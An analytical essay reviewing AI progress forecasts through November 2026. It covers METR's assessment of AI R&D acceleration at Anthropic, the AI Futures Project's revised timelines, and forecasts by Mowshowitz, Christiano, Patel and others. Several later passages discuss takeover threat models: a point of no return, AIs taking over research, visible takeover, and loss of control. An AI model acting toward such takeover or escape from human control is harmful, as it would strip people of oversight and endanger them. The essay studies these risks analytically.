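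Mowshowitz's criticism holds only if insiders' statements depended more on the facts than they do in this example. He had some evidence that they did. Six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, the kind of claim Redwood said it would believe. But Mowshowitz also notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Either these people, who study the question closely, had ignored good evidence, as he thinks, or the public evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Readers who ignored the system card were six weeks late, a small mistake. Whether they should have believed insiders a year or two earlier depends on whether insiders had a good record.

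### How 18 months of forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared what happened over 18 months with forecasts by superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events), AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself. His formal forecasts came from LEAP, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. On the first two benchmarks in the table, he had been more optimistic about AI than most.

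| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
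| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd found that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18. Amodei's prediction about code fits this pattern, since he allowed six months and Redwood's guess is nine to 15. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the breakthroughs in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given AI a 7% chance of making such a breakthrough by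 the end of 2027.

AI 2027 also did well. Todd cites its authors' estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Its revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Assessments of forecasters' accuracy differ. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a different survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench and fairly close on two other tests. It was far too low only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

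How forecasts err also depends on the period. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded six years later that their predictions had been neither too slow nor too fast overall. Forecasts from 2022, like Todd's, were too slow. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but it did so in 2025.

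Todd's 18-month record is weaker evidence than the number of rows in the table suggests, because the results are not independent. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, and the new one held. He says this is a big reason his forecasts, especially the earlier ones, were too slow, though the results for three of his five formal forecasts still fell within the ranges he had given. In such a period, people who always expect fast progress do best, whether or not they know anything special. If progress had slowed, company leaders might well have done worst, and this record can't show whether they would have foreseen a slowdown or admitted it. It does count against the view that their statements about the near future were mostly sales talk.

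Much of the table also consists of benchmarks, on which AI does better than it does at work. Naam compared time horizons model by model and found that the gap at 80% reliability was 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Todd and other forecasters who expected little change in GDP or employment by now were right.

In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected the previous summer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The gap between the crowd and the companies is therefore smaller than the headlines suggest. Nobody has tested whether Todd's rule for six-month predictions also holds for longer ones. If it does, something that a company leader in February 2025 expected in two years would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031, a range that includes the current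 Metaculus date for general AI.

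## Mowshowitz's own expectations, from April 2025 to November 2026

In April 2025 Mowshowitz wrote more about how fast AI would improve once it could do research than about when that would happen. Dwarkesh Patel spent much of his interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander doubting that AI could speed up its own development as much as AI 2027 requires. Mowshowitz disagreed with Patel almost every time, and sometimes thought that Kokotajlo and Alexander had conceded too much.

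### The takeoff arguments

Patel's main doubt was about computing power. The teams that do the core work at AI companies are small, and Patel thought there was a reason for that. One Napoleon may be worth 40,000 soldiers, Patel argued, but ten Napoleons are not worth 400,000. Kokotajlo answered that the scenario already assumes steeply diminishing returns from adding minds. Its gains come mostly from AIs that think faster and choose better experiments, and the number of AIs soon stops being the limit. Patel asked for a historical case in which one input grew enormously, the others did not, and progress continued anyway. Kokotajlo offered the industrial revolution, when economic growth was no longer tied to population growth. Mowshowitz found all this convincing and called broad scepticism "a rather bizarre position to take".

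Kokotajlo did allow for scarce chips, which is why his fivefold speedup in algorithms from superhuman coders came to only 2.5 times overall. Suppose algorithms normally supply a share a of progress and additional computing power supplies the rest. If only the algorithms speed up, the overall speedup is

5a + (1 − a),

which equals 2.5 when a is 0.375. The guess therefore amounts to saying that algorithms supply a bit more than a third of progress. With the same share, his 25-fold speedup from superhuman AI researchers would make overall progress ten times as fast.

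When Patel doubted that copies of an AI could soon run a large organisation, Alexander pointed to insects with identical genes, which coordinate extremely well. Kokotajlo said a week for the AIs would be like a year for people. Mowshowitz expected hardly any delay, because most of what makes human organisations inefficient is that their members want different things and don't trust each other. His argument assumes that the copies share goals, which Patel had granted for the sake of argument.

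Kokotajlo agreed that the AIs would need experience outside the datacenter, but he thought they would learn more from each real-world experiment than people do. In the scenario, they have about a year to do this. Patel objected that much progress comes from cultures that accumulate knowledge over generations. Mowshowitz called this objection "intelligence denialism" and replied that people relied on culture because they were not clever enough and did not live long enough to progress without it.

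Alexander and Patel disagreed about whether factories could make a million robots a month after a year. Alexander argued that companies could buy and convert existing factories. Conversions in the Second World War took about three years, with many blunders and no superintelligence to help. Patel thought robots were more complex and expected a robot economy to need ten years to become self-sustaining. Mowshowitz thought it bizarre not to expect rapid progress in robots after superintelligence, even if it took longer than in the scenario.

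He gives a real reason for his view on coordination, but on computing power and robots he mostly expresses confidence rather than giving reasons. The arguments about experiments and robots also assume that superintelligence already exists, so someone could accept them and still expect it to arrive in 2060.

Between 2023 and mid-2026, Mowshowitz seems not to have given a dated probability for any of AI 2027's milestones. The closest he came was in June 2025, when he said his median for the superhuman coder was substantially later than 2027, without naming a year.

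### METR's report on Anthropic

Much better evidence about the speedup came on 5 November 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they saw benchmark results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees, but they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

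METR estimated that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this drop. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

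METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic removed the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the question.

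Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. He thought the results for unreleased models were particularly important because they don't fit an argument one could make from public models alone, that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. He made only minor updates to his own expectations, but without earlier probabilities to compare, it is hard to tell how large his previous updates were.

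### How the AI Futures Project got back to 2027

The report had a far larger effect on the AI 2027 team. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029.

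Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a SAR to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Their forecasts had returned to 2027, the year in the scenario's title. Even Kokotajlo's median had moved away from that year before the scenario was published.

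They began by separating AI's contribution to METR's doubling from that of other causes. If AI supplies 80% of a twofold speedup on a logarithmic scale, its part is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and other causes supply the remaining factor of 1.15. This fits the 1.7 they published. In August, the probability of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three. The speedup was five months ahead of AI 2027, although the team had judged in August that events overall were moving more slowly than in the scenario.

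The 1.7 speedup is uncertain because METR's estimate is. Applying the same calculation to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.4. A speedup of 1.2 would not be surprising, since it is within what Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to date the SAR:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs.
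- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their existing model that show a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if they also require a speedup of 1.2 in May.

The last of these is the least convincing. When a model assigns a probability of less than 4% to what happened, the runs that pass the filter are an unusual minority, and the model may be wrong in ways that no choice of settings can fix. The team could not confidently explain why the model had failed. The simpler methods agree more closely with each other, but they rely heavily on data from one company over about a year.

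METR's doubling also implies that AI helps individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes through the steps. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. An AI's capabilities depend on both training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

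√(labour × experiment compute).

With no extra computing power, labour would have to rise 4 to 9 times, which is the square of the speedup. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates about 10 times. Anthropic's employees report about 12 times.

I would not put much weight on that agreement. Employees had reported a fourfold coding speedup in April, but Kokotajlo's best guess in August was still only twofold. The formula is also sensitive to the assumption about computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the acceleration was likely caused in part by more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR considered. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, Cotra's formula needs 6.25 times as much labour, but only about three times as much if experiment compute has also doubled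 relative to its old trend. Patel's original doubt about chips therefore still applies in this form.

### What Mowshowitz expected on 18 November

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the new forecasts had moved in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody did anything to slow AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

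He did not give exact numbers, but if he meant about 40–45% for 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028, his median would be in early 2028. That is probably a good deal earlier than he expected in June 2025, since the superhuman coder is an easier milestone.

Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but also a mistake to treat it as the baseline. Small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can move the dates a lot. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than this, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This comes close to titotal's advice to choose plans that work in many outcomes, but Mowshowitz also says he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company builds it in 2027. No plan he has seen therefore passes his own test, and he concludes that people need more time.

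He also warns that people who argue about timelines are often dating different events. He lists six things that "time until" can refer to:

1. The development of an AI system with particular abilities, such as a SAR.
2. Some effect on the physical world.
3. The point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice.
4. AI taking over AI research, with people effectively out of the loop.
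5. A visible takeover, in which AIs are clearly in charge.
6. The death of every human being.

These could be far apart in time. A company might have a SAR for months before handing over its research, and people might pass the point of no return without noticing, long before any visible takeover. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could realistically pass that point during 2027, though he considers it unlikely. He accepts that neither the point of no return nor the start of recursive self-improvement would be a single moment, but finds it useful to talk as if each were.

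### Christiano, Patel and the sceptics

The forecasts that others gave in November illustrate the problem, because hardly any two of them are about the same event.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | About one in three within a year |
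| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave three lectures and an interview about the danger. Two days after his own forecast, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* and urged readers to listen to all of it. Christiano's one-in-three estimate assumes that nobody slows down. He puts the risk of losing control of AI within the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready. He thinks that if they built a very powerful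 AI first and then tried to delay its release, somebody would probably steal it or the techniques behind it.

Christiano's forecast is compatible with Mowshowitz's. An AI that could overthrow the government would be far more capable than a SAR, so anyone who gives such an AI a one-in-three chance of existing by November 2027 ought to think a SAR at least that likely by then.

Patel changed position the most. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that AI needed at least most of a decade to match the best human AI researchers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects this within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Two reasons were METR's report and Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But mathematics seems to have mattered most. In April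 2025 Patel had asked why models that know so much make so few discoveries by connecting what they know. By November 2026 AI had done this hundreds of times in mathematics, and had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions, as opposed to proving things. Patel answered that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know which method trains a better model, and it can test that. This is a good answer for improvements that a quick experiment can detect, but a weaker one for work that takes months to judge or has no agreed measure. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still held that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less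 productive at ordinary jobs.

Tadepalli's main objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated, which Patel's argument about AI research does not cover. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, while people with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from a SAR to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. Tadepalli finds this plausible but is not sure of it. I think he is right that METR's report should not change anyone's mind about that step, but the report is relevant to Mowshowitz's forecast, which is mainly about the SAR.

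A shortage of computing power could also interrupt the process earlier. Lifland and colleagues include a toy model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in around a year. His prediction assumes a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement through better software, without needing more chips. Whether that would happen is largely what Patel and Kokotajlo argued about in April 2025.

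Ramez Naam compares benchmark results with real work at OpenAI, which raises a different doubt about METR's estimate, because the index behind it is built from benchmarks. His evidence would weaken METR's conclusion about speed only if the gap between AI's scores and its performance at work were growing. If performance at work stays a fixed distance behind the scores, it will improve twice as fast whenever the scores do.

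Erdil is sceptical about dates but agrees with Kokotajlo on more than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Neither thinks this is a huge difference, and both say that even a 20% chance justifies a serious plan. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
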